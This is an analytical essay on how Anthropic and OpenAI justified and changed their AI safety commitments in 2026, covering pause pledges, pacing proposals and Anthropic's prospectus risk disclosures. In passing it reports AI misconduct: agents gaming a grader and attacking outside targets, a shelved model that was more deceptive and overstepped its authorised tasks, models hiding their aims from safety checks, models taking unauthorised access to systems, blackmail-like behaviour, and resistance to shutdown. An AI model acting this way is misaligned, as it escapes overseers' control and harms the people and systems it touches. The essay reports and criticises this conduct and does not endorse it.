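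Anthropic didn't claim to know how hard alignment would be, so it planned for three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, existing training methods are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a lot of research can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can align very advanced AI, so nobody should build it. Anthropic didn't give probabilities for these scenarios. In *How difficult will Anthropic say the AI alignment problem is?*, a small play-money prediction market, traders put 56% on the company eventually choosing the intermediate scenario, 11% on the optimistic, 4% on the pessimistic, and 29% on it not saying before 2030.

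The case for having a careful company at the frontier depends heavily on how hard alignment is, and it is strongest if alignment is hard but possible. If alignment is easy, less careful companies will manage it too. If it is impossible, Anthropic's success brings disaster closer, unless the company stops and persuades the others to stop.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives a recent version of the argument. Together with the 2023 statement, it runs roughly as follows:

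1. Many companies and countries can build powerful AI, and some will do so whether or not Anthropic takes part.
2. How dangerous AI turns out to be depends on the people who build and govern it, and the right choices can make the risk very small.
3. Some safety research needs the most capable models.
4. A leading company can pull its rivals towards safer practices.
5. Therefore a careful company should build AI at the frontier.

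Amodei calls Anthropic's influence on rivals a "Race to the Top". When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

Critics mainly reject the claim that the right choices can make the risk very small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and says Amodei has to believe it because nothing else would justify the strategy. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate. If he is right, the benefit of getting rivals to copy a company's practices doesn't make up for the harm of getting them to copy its speed. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks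 that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks such a slowdown would probably require an international agreement.

The argument also needs a premise that isn't on the list, namely that the good Anthropic does outweighs the harm of speeding everyone up. Amodei concedes "a real tension" here, because the leading company has the most influence over the others but also accelerates the field. Suppose that competition from Anthropic raises the chance of catastrophe by a fraction a, and that its research and example then remove a fraction s of the total. The world is safer with Anthropic in it only if

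(1 + a)(1 − s) < 1

If a is 25%, s has to be more than 20%. Nobody has measured either number. Amodei says that Anthropic's track record validates the strategy, and that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. That is decent evidence of sincerity, but weak evidence of how large s is.

### OpenAI's argument

The reasoning in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* depends much less on rivals:

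1. AGI could bring great benefits, but also massive risks.
2. Nobody can work out in advance how to handle it, because what seems right in theory often turns out strangely in practice.
3. People can learn to handle powerful AI by using weaker versions of it.
4. A gradual transition gives people and institutions time to adapt and to regulate.
5. Therefore OpenAI should build increasingly powerful systems and release them one after another.

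OpenAI wants to avoid situations in which the world has only "one shot to get it right". Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* explains the reasoning, which is that people can prepare better for technical and political problems when they have concrete AIs to think about. This argument would work even if OpenAI had no competitors, whereas Anthropic's would lose most of its force if everyone else stopped building AI.

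The argument's weakest premise is that lessons from weaker systems carry over to much stronger ones. Pachocki, OpenAI's own chief scientist, cast doubt on this in September 2026 when he warned that AI may not apply human principles in new situations. A company could learn to manage every model it releases and still be unprepared for the first one that can evade its methods.

The transition may also be less gradual than it appears from public releases. If AI speeds up research inside the labs, their unreleased models could move further ahead of the released ones, and the public would then be learning from systems that are already out of date.

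OpenAI later used its argument for gradual release to criticise its own past caution. In 2019 it had temporarily withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, the company came to see this as "outsized caution" and blamed it on having imagined AGI as a sudden breakthrough. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, objected that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages, which was already the gradual approach it now favours.

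By 2026 OpenAI had a second argument, that it was building very capable AI partly to learn how to make such AI safe. Altman and Pachocki wrote that enough progress on alignment will require AIs working alongside people, and in September OpenAI named help with alignment as one reason for automating research. For this to work, AI has to become good enough to solve alignment before it becomes dangerous enough to need the solution. Lifland calls the companies' plans for using AI this way "nebulous", and doubts that even with such help anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence. OpenAI itself wrote in 2025 that "obviously" nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them.

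### A promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards that each level required, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" whenever it scaled AI faster than it could follow the required safety procedures.

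Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic promises to delay development as needed only while it believes it has a significant lead. According to Firstpost, the company confirmed to Business Insider that it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause", even when its models become too capable for existing safety measures.

Anthropic's old promise depended on whether its safeguards were ready. The new one also depends on its position in the race, which Anthropic judges for itself. The new promise is therefore weakest when the race is closest, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

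Anthropic gave several reasons for narrowing its safety pledge. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes the main one, that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic had also hoped for an industry consensus on the risks, which never came. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive thought unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that a board member preferred flexibility to tying the company "to the mast". AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reports that the company also found its capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" in practice than it had expected.

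The point about competitors is serious, but it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Its hope that others would follow is what had changed. The ambiguity of the thresholds is a better reason, since it is hard to carry out a pause that depends on crossing a threshold if nobody can tell where the threshold is. But that doesn't explain why Anthropic resolved the doubt in favour of continuing.

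Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the pause with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, regular risk reports and reviews by outsiders. The roadmap lists public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and the company grades itself against them. The risk reports come out every three to six months, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026). The policy also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

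The risk reports have been useful, since METR found faults in the evidence or wording of both the February and August reports. But outsiders got this regular evidence of Anthropic's conduct in place of a promise about it, and many of them thought this a poor exchange. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any AI company's safety commitments worthless.

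Outsiders could show that Anthropic had changed its position only because it had published its policy. The old versions are still online, so anyone can compare them. Anthropic lists marked-up comparisons for the three smaller updates that followed version 3.0 by the end of May, but not for version 3.0 itself, where readers needed one most. Journalists reported the dropped promise on the day of the change, with an executive's explanation. But Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as a "voluntary framework", and no customer, regulator or critic had the power to hold the company to the old text.

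### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, less than seven months after Anthropic dropped the pause, its chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the system that graded it. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over much of the internet.

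He still thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense. He wrote that studying alignment on the models of that time was like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and act on their own, so researchers can learn a lot from them. He estimated that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent the time on alignment. But he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting" training or technical progress.

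Amodei's plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic unilaterally committed to giving evaluators this access, but the rest of the plan required its rivals and governments to act. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights Amodei's reason for wanting evaluators. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models and their risks, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

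In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei proposed a federal law and listed what Anthropic was already doing.

| Subject | What Anthropic does alone | What Amodei wants for every frontier company |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Has given them employee-like access | The same, by law |
| Wait before a new model helps to improve later ones | 14 days, as an experiment | 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could lengthen |
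| Training | Delayed pretraining of its next model from November to January | A risk assessment before each new frontier model, and government power to block training |
| Release | Paused general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse | Mandatory outside testing, and government power to block releases |
| Limits on the industry's pace | – | Agreement among companies in democracies, then with countries such as China |

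*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models to working on alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. It is hard to tell whether that number is reassuring without knowing how serious the issues were.

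Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic came close to keeping it by delaying a more powerful model because the safeguards weren't good enough. It says it will wait longer if they still aren't by January. Amodei stresses that no incident forced the delay. In February the company had argued that pausing alone would let the least careful developers set the pace. That argument was less pressing by November because OpenAI had slowed down too. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic is willing to wait, though no one can count on it doing the same next time.

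### How much time the delays buy

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated the effect of each measure on two milestones, AI that can do all of AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waits of 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
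| Waits of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

They estimated that the six-week delay to pretraining would set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though they think their model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. That may be true of Anthropic's commercial position, but on these estimates about 95% of the delay would not carry over to dangerous capabilities.

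These numbers are medians from a speculative model, with wide uncertainty. Still, even the legal waiting period falls well short of the year or two that Amodei said would greatly reduce the risk. To get that much time, he would need the government to block models or the companies to agree on limits, and he has described both less precisely than the waiting period.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, harshly criticizes the 14-day wait. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the most dangerous AI, so the waits would total 84 days. He compares the industry to a car driving through thick fog at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei is proposing to slow to 85 km/h when the driver should stop.

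Amodei argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is in effect a promise about what Anthropic would do in the pessimistic scenario of 2023. The promise would be more useful if he said what evidence would convince him.

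### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, called the November plan regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). He had already responded to the first essay within a day. Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026) reports that Sacks advised the companies to slow down voluntarily and ask for nothing in return, and that he favored disciplining them through product liability rather than a system of government approval. "I think this is becoming a panic", he told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

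His advice to slow down voluntarily is better than it might seem. In February the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation, but OpenAI's two-week pause and Anthropic's delay have since shown that companies can slow down at least a little on their own.

The details of the November plan don't fit the charge of regulatory capture well. A company trying to write rules in its own favour would usually want federal law to override stricter state laws and protect it from lawsuits. But Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that complying with the law should not shield a company from liability. The waiting period would also hurt the company with the best model most, because a competitor a few months behind could use the time to catch up.

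The charge is stronger against the September plan, in which rivals would agree to limit how fast they improve their products. Competition law exists largely to prevent such agreements, whatever the motive. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but he wants regulation rather than an industry that polices itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares. Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's essay, which Amodei's supporters could take as a sign that agreement is possible and Karpf's supporters could take as a reason for suspicion.

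### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's share sale, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published a statement titled *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*. The signers accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build recursively self-improving AI, although the company itself warns that such AI could escape human control and concentrate power. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause.

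*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, including those of Nobel Prize, Turing Award and Fields Medal winners. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) also lists Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Beff Jezos, a leading voice of the movement to speed AI up. Signatories who want AI to stop are unlikely to share one objection to Anthropic with those who want it to go faster, and the two groups may agree only that the company shouldn't present itself as the safe choice. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a wider, acrimonious split between the company and the safety movement that helped to create it.

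If the frontier argument is sound, a company can warn about a technology while building it without contradicting itself, so the statement mainly persuades people who already reject that argument. The statement's factual claim is stronger. Amodei says that AI building its own successors without human involvement would be "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company". But Anthropic has said that it now meets its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, and METR found that Anthropic's progress was running at about twice the earlier pace. Anthropic may not intend to fully automate that work, but it has quickly come a long way toward doing so. Its top grades in the AI Safety Index don't refute the statement either, because the best of nine companies can still be unsafe.

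Anthropic doesn't seem to have replied directly. Amodei's essay came out twelve days later and addressed the accusation of racing. He denied that the Race to the Top means hurrying to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind. Mowshowitz was unconvinced, because Amodei also admits that the strategy works better for a company in the lead and that leading accelerates everyone. The essay has a partial answer in a footnote, where Amodei says the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Critics could reasonably ask why Anthropic doesn't pursue it without trying to lead.

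### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI began slowing down its AI training in August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" hacking threshold in the company's safety framework. The same day, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was also moving resources to safety. Because the framework was public, outsiders knew what "Critical" was supposed to mean and could ask how OpenAI had determined whether Astra met that threshold when it began releasing the model a few weeks later.

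On 23 September, Altman told the United Nations Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). Taken literally, this would rule out building frontier AI, since no developer can bring the risk to zero. Amodei's aim of making the risk "very small" is at least achievable.

Five days later, Reuters reported, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an update it had planned to release in October. OpenAI confirmed the decision, and Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The details came from the *Journal*, which reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

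This was probably the clearest case in 2026 of a frontier company giving up a product because of how the model behaved. It would have been a strong public demonstration of OpenAI's safety process if the company had published the test results and the standard the model failed to meet.

In November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. That month it also described its safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which follows a model from training to release. Researchers first confine the model to sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep it away from outside systems. They test its alignment and monitor its behaviour closely before and during use inside the company, and they add protections against misuse after release. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

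An outsider would need both models' scores on the same tests, and the pass mark for each, to tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra is better aligned than the model OpenAI shelved or whether OpenAI lowered its standard. Anthropic's 14-day wait is even harder to check from outside because it concerns how the company's own research teams use a model. The embedded evaluators could check it if Anthropic gives them access and lets them publish their findings.

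## Anthropic's share prospectus

Anthropic had much less freedom over the contents of its share prospectus than it has over its safety framework, or than Amodei has over his essays. Anyone who sells shares to the American public has to disclose the main risks of buying them, and buyers can sue over risks that the seller left out. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It filed the prospectus publicly on 26 October and sold the shares in November.

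### What the law requires

The Securities Act of 1933 requires a company to register its shares with the SEC before it sells them to the public, and a company doing this for the first time normally uses Form S-1. Most of the form is the prospectus, where the company describes its business, its managers and their pay, who controls the votes, and what it will do with the money. The company must also include audited accounts and a section on risk factors, which are the material risks of investing in its shares. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

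SEC staff read and comment on drafts of a prospectus, but the agency does not certify that the final version is accurate. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus and that claiming otherwise is a crime.

Section 11 of the Act lets buyers sue if the prospectus misstates a material fact, or omits one that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. They can sue the company, the executives who signed the filing, every director and the banks that underwrote the sale, and they don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and banks can avoid liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company can't. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, counts 22 banks on Anthropic's sale, led by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley.

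The State of AI argued in September that the prospectus differed from everything Anthropic had said before because the company can be held liable for what it says in the risk factors. For the previous five years, it argued, Anthropic could talk about existential risk with little consequence, and its brand could even benefit. This argument holds for facts and omissions, but less so for the size of a danger, because a statement that something "could" happen is true whether the chance is 1% or 50%.

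### Why there are many warnings and few dates

Under a 1995 law, investors generally can't sue a listed company successfully over a failed forecast if the company labelled it as a forecast and included meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Congress excluded first share sales from this "safe harbour". The usual explanation is that a company new to the market has no record of public reports against which buyers can check its forecasts, and has a strong incentive to exaggerate.

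A company selling shares for the first time has some legal defences. Courts may find that a forecast misled no one because it came with specific warnings, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement merely because it turns out wrong. But buyers can argue that the company left out facts that undercut its opinion. To answer that argument, Anthropic might have to show a court its internal forecasts.

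Suppose Anthropic had repeated in the prospectus its 2025 statement that it expected powerful AI by early 2027. If no such AI arrived and the shares fell from the offer price of $83 to $50, buyers could claim up to $33 on each of the 980 million shares sold, or about $32 billion in total. They would have to show that the statement was misleading when Anthropic made it, and the company could argue that the price fell for other reasons. Anthropic might well win, but including the statement would still have exposed it to the risk of a large loss.

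By contrast, the company has an incentive to include warnings. The most that buyers could recover under section 11 is what the company sold the shares for, in this case $81.3 billion. A paragraph with one chance in a million of defeating a claim of that size is worth about $81,000, which is probably more than it costs to write. Lawyers therefore include almost every warning they can think of, so readers can infer little from a warning about how likely management thinks the event is.

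Companies have a legal reason to disclose problems that have already occurred, because courts have let investors sue companies that described a risk as hypothetical after it had happened. In 2021, an appeals court let such a claim proceed against Google's parent company, Alphabet, over a security flaw in its social network Google+. An AI company could face a similar claim if it wrote only that its models might misbehave when they already had.

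### What Anthropic told investors

Risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares the length of this section with those in other technology companies' filings. Anthropic's has 69,800 words and Meta's had 15,600. The second longest, with 50,400, is from Quantinuum, a quantum computer maker not generally seen as a danger to humanity, so length appears to be a poor measure of danger.

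Most of the coverage quoted Anthropic's statement that "concerns have been raised both within our organization" and by researchers, regulators and others that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In the same sentence, Anthropic wrote that the danger arises if developers and users lack appropriate safeguards, and particularly if someone misuses or weaponises the systems or lets them act with a high degree of autonomy.

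*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several other passages about Anthropic's own models and methods. Anthropic wrote that its models now get around some safety techniques more easily, for example by hiding their aims, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". It also wrote that the models increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research". If a misaligned model did that work badly or dishonestly, it could introduce flaws into the training of its successors. Mills adds that the models may do more work than human reviewers have time to check.

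Anthropic also conceded that its models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Its success depends on having the best models, which puts it under commercial pressure to improve capabilities. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), a September report on the prospectus, adds that the company could not promise investors a clear return on its safety spending.

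Anthropic warned that claims from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could pay. For investors, this means that the company could owe far more than its insurance covers. Victims might also never receive compensation, although a prospectus does not need to state that risk.

Some of the disclosures are about past events. Mills reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. It also disclosed that its models had shown behaviour resembling blackmail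 and had tried to resist being shut down.

The filing appears to give no date for powerful AI and no probability of catastrophe. On whether its technology might kill people, Anthropic wrote that people had raised concerns. Ortutay and Mills report no date or probability, and the ten main points that Mowshowitz (2026) draws from the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* include neither. Reporters who searched the risk factors for alarming material would very likely have mentioned a number. The filing is much more precise about finances. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces figures from it that put the operating loss for the first half of 2026 at $693 million.

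### Candid or played down

Mowshowitz, who has followed Anthropic closely for years, thinks the filing plays down the danger "quite a lot". He complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He thinks the company wants to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible.

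Most of the press had the opposite impression. Mills called the document "an unusually candid warning" and said Anthropic was the first company in modern history to go to "such existential extremes". Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) described the disclosures as unusually exhaustive. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quoted an expert as saying that "this is not an ordinary technology risk".

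On the sentence about extinction, Mowshowitz has the better of it. "Concerns have been raised" leaves out who raised them and how seriously management takes them. It is also about the safest thing a lawyer could write, since nobody could dispute that such concerns exist. A version in the active voice, using only what was already public, might read:

> Our chief executive has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation at 10 to 25%. Our head of alignment science thinks there is a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within ten years. We do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

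An investor would learn much more from that. Printing it would also be risky, because the company would be stating two men's guesses as facts about its business. Anthropic could have reported the estimates as personal opinions, but chose not to.

The sentence still deserves some credit. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) points out that Amodei had already signed a statement on extinction risk in 2023, so only the warning's place in a securities filing was new. But Anthropic wrote that people inside the company shared the concerns, when it could have attributed them entirely to outsiders, and it did so in a document that its directors would have to defend in court.

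The passage about measuring alignment supports the press's view. In it, Anthropic wrote about its own models rather than other people's concerns, and admitted that one of its main safety tools may be getting worse. Pachocki made the same kind of admission about chain of thought at OpenAI. Both admissions matter because a company's assurances about alignment are worth less if it can't measure alignment. The disclosure of the password incident is even better because it describes a specific event that someone could investigate. The rule about hypothetical risks probably helped prompt Anthropic to disclose it.

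Both readings fit the passage about safety work falling behind. The admission is frank, but Anthropic then described the consequences as more safety incidents, regulatory intervention and damage to its reputation, any of which "could adversely affect our business". Companies end nearly every risk factor this way, whether it concerns a catastrophe or a chip shortage. After 93 pages of such endings, a reader may well conclude, as Mowshowitz did, that Anthropic sees alignment as one business problem among many.

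In these passages, Anthropic is candid about what its models have done and about the weaknesses of its methods, but evasive about how likely it thinks a disaster is. That likelihood is also what it has the least legal reason to be precise about.

### Research by AI as a business plan

Mowshowitz's most important claim is that Anthropic's business plan centres on "closing the loop", which he equates with recursive self-improvement. He writes that Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. On the day of the sale, according to Direct Message News, Max Tegmark accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about recursive self-improvement while boasting to investors that it was their "competitive advantage".

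Both men want AI development to slow down, so they are not neutral readers of the prospectus. But it is public, so anyone can check their description against the text.

The plan seems to conflict with Amodei's warning against letting AI build its successors without human involvement. The two are compatible if "closing the loop" means that AI does most of the research while people still direct it. But the phrase suggests little role for people, and a company that believes it must automate research to survive will find it hard to stop short of removing them. The plan is the most useful part of the prospectus for outsiders. Anthropic's public statements treat faster AI research mainly as something that is happening and needs careful handling, but on Mowshowitz's reading, the company presents it to investors as something it has to bring about.

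In the risk factors, Anthropic warns that, with models contributing to its research, AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" (quoted by Ortutay). An investor who read the whole filing would have found both the plan and the hazard, but perhaps not the connection between them.

### The same risks in different words

| Subject | In the prospectus | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
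| Extinction | "Concerns have been raised" | Hubinger gives a personal estimate of more than 10% within a decade |
| Powerful AI | No date that the coverage reports | In March 2025 the company expected it in late 2026 or early 2027 |
| AI that improves itself | Progress could outrun safeguards and hurt the business | On its website, Anthropic wrote that it "might increase the risks of humans losing control" |
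| AI training its successor | Central to the business plan, as Mowshowitz reads it | Clark told Axios it was more likely than not by the end of 2028 |
| Slowing down | Mostly a matter for the whole industry, as Mowshowitz reads it | Amodei promised at the opening bell to take "as long as is necessary" |

None of the rows contains an outright contradiction, but in each, people outside the share sale got the more definite statement. This is odd for a system designed to get more information out of companies, but liability makes a company precise about things it can verify, which don't include forecasts of extinction.

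The row on slowing down is the most awkward for Anthropic. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the company would admit embedded evaluators on its own but would take the other steps in Amodei's plan only together with its rivals. By the end of November, Anthropic had done more than it had promised in its prospectus, delaying training of its next model and imposing a 14-day wait on its own researchers. Because share buyers can sue over a broken promise, it is sensible for a company to promise less than it intends to do, so outsiders may not be able to infer its full intentions from its prospectus.

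### Losses that shareholders do not bear

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the document counts what AI could cost Anthropic's shareholders and leaves out what it could cost everybody else. This follows from how shares work. If an accident does damage D and the company is worth V, then

shareholders' loss = the smaller of D and V

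because shareholders can lose their investment but don't have to pay the company's debts. At the offer price Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion. For its shareholders, then, an accident that did $1.5 trillion of damage and one that killed everyone on Earth would be equally bad as investments. All the harm above that amount falls on other people, and a document for investors has no column for it.

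Chakravorti, the dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, proposes that Anthropic publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement". He and Oxfam have compiled a register of 103 risks from AI, with details of who was harmed. Checking the prospectus against the register, he finds only one mention of people's overreliance on AI and none of the loss of their skills. Some of his examples are a poor fit, such as a fraud algorithm that wrongly flagged people in the Netherlands, since Anthropic can't be expected to account for harms from every kind of AI. But the proposal has a natural legal basis, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires such companies to weigh the interests of people their conduct affects as well as those of their shareholders, and to report periodically on how they have done so. Chakravorti says Anthropic's disclosures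 on this describe effort rather than results. A section with the staff's estimates of the risk of catastrophe and the results of the company's alignment tests would be a good start.

Anthropic's prospectus also listed as a risk factor that its public statements about the dangers of AI "may be used against us in litigation". Seventeen days after the filing, the nonprofits that sued five AI companies used Anthropic's statements against it. This gives other companies a reason to say less about the dangers of AI, and a prospectus probably can't remove that reason.

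### SpaceX, OpenAI and Google

SpaceX, which owns xAI, published its prospectus in May 2026. According to Ortutay, its risk factors took up 38 of more than 250 pages. That is at most about 15% of the document, compared with 28% of Anthropic's, and the 38 pages also covered rockets and satellites. Mills judged that Anthropic was the first to go to such extremes, which implies that SpaceX had not gone as far on AI, even though its chief executive had told a jury that AI could kill everyone. If so, the two companies described a similar technology very differently under the same disclosure rules.

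Part of the difference may be legitimate, because what counts as material depends on the company. A disaster involving AI would threaten all of Anthropic's business but only part of SpaceX's. The difference also shows how much the rules leave to each company's judgement. A shorter list doesn't mean that xAI's models are safer, and xAI scored far below Anthropic in the AI Safety Index.

OpenAI has confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, as Anthropic did in June, and Parekh reports that its listing is now expected in 2027. Companies normally have to publish such a filing at least 15 days before they start presenting the shares to investors, so outsiders will have some time to examine it. Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI, too, will have to disclose risks, perhaps including existential ones. It will be worth checking how the prospectus treats the March 2028 target for an automated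 AI researcher. If the date is missing, OpenAI's lawyers will have judged it too uncertain to defend, or too likely to be read as a promise.

Google has been public since 2004, so investors learn about its AI risks mainly from Alphabet's annual reports. In the report for 2018, Alphabet warned that products using AI could raise "new or exacerbate existing ethical, technological, legal, and other challenges", which might hurt its brands and revenue. In later reports it added generative AI and the liability that could result from problems with using it responsibly. This language is much milder than Anthropic's, and again AI harm is a smaller share of the risks to a company with a huge advertising business. Because the safe harbour covers forecasts in annual reports, Alphabet could publish a date for AGI there with less legal risk than Anthropic would have faced in October, but it has not adopted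 Hassabis's estimate of a 50% chance by 2030.

### The sale and what comes next

The filing drew political attention at once. 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic一天两被问询 IPO文件引美议员关注* that on 27 October Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amodei asking whether Anthropic's safety controls matched its models' capabilities and how going public would affect the risks, with answers due by 3 November. The same day, three Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Anthropic and four other companies to list incidents in which models had escaped control or someone had bypassed their safeguards, and to report new ones within 48 hours. The requests came from members of the minority party, and there was no sign that they delayed the sale. The day before trading began, Warren complained that Anthropic had failed to answer for the potential threat to Americans' retirement savings.

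On 2 November Anthropic amended the filing to add its third-quarter results. CNBC, quoted by Tsai, reported revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of the year. Direct Message News was still quoting the sentence about existential risk the day after trading began, so the sentence had stayed in the filing through comments from the regulator, advice from 22 banks and three weeks of press coverage.

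None of this put buyers off. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) reports that Anthropic had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share but settled on $83. In a video for investors, Amodei said that if people do this right, "we can create an age of miracles". Trading began on 19 November. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* called the offering the largest in history, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June. The shares ended their first day at just over $97, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

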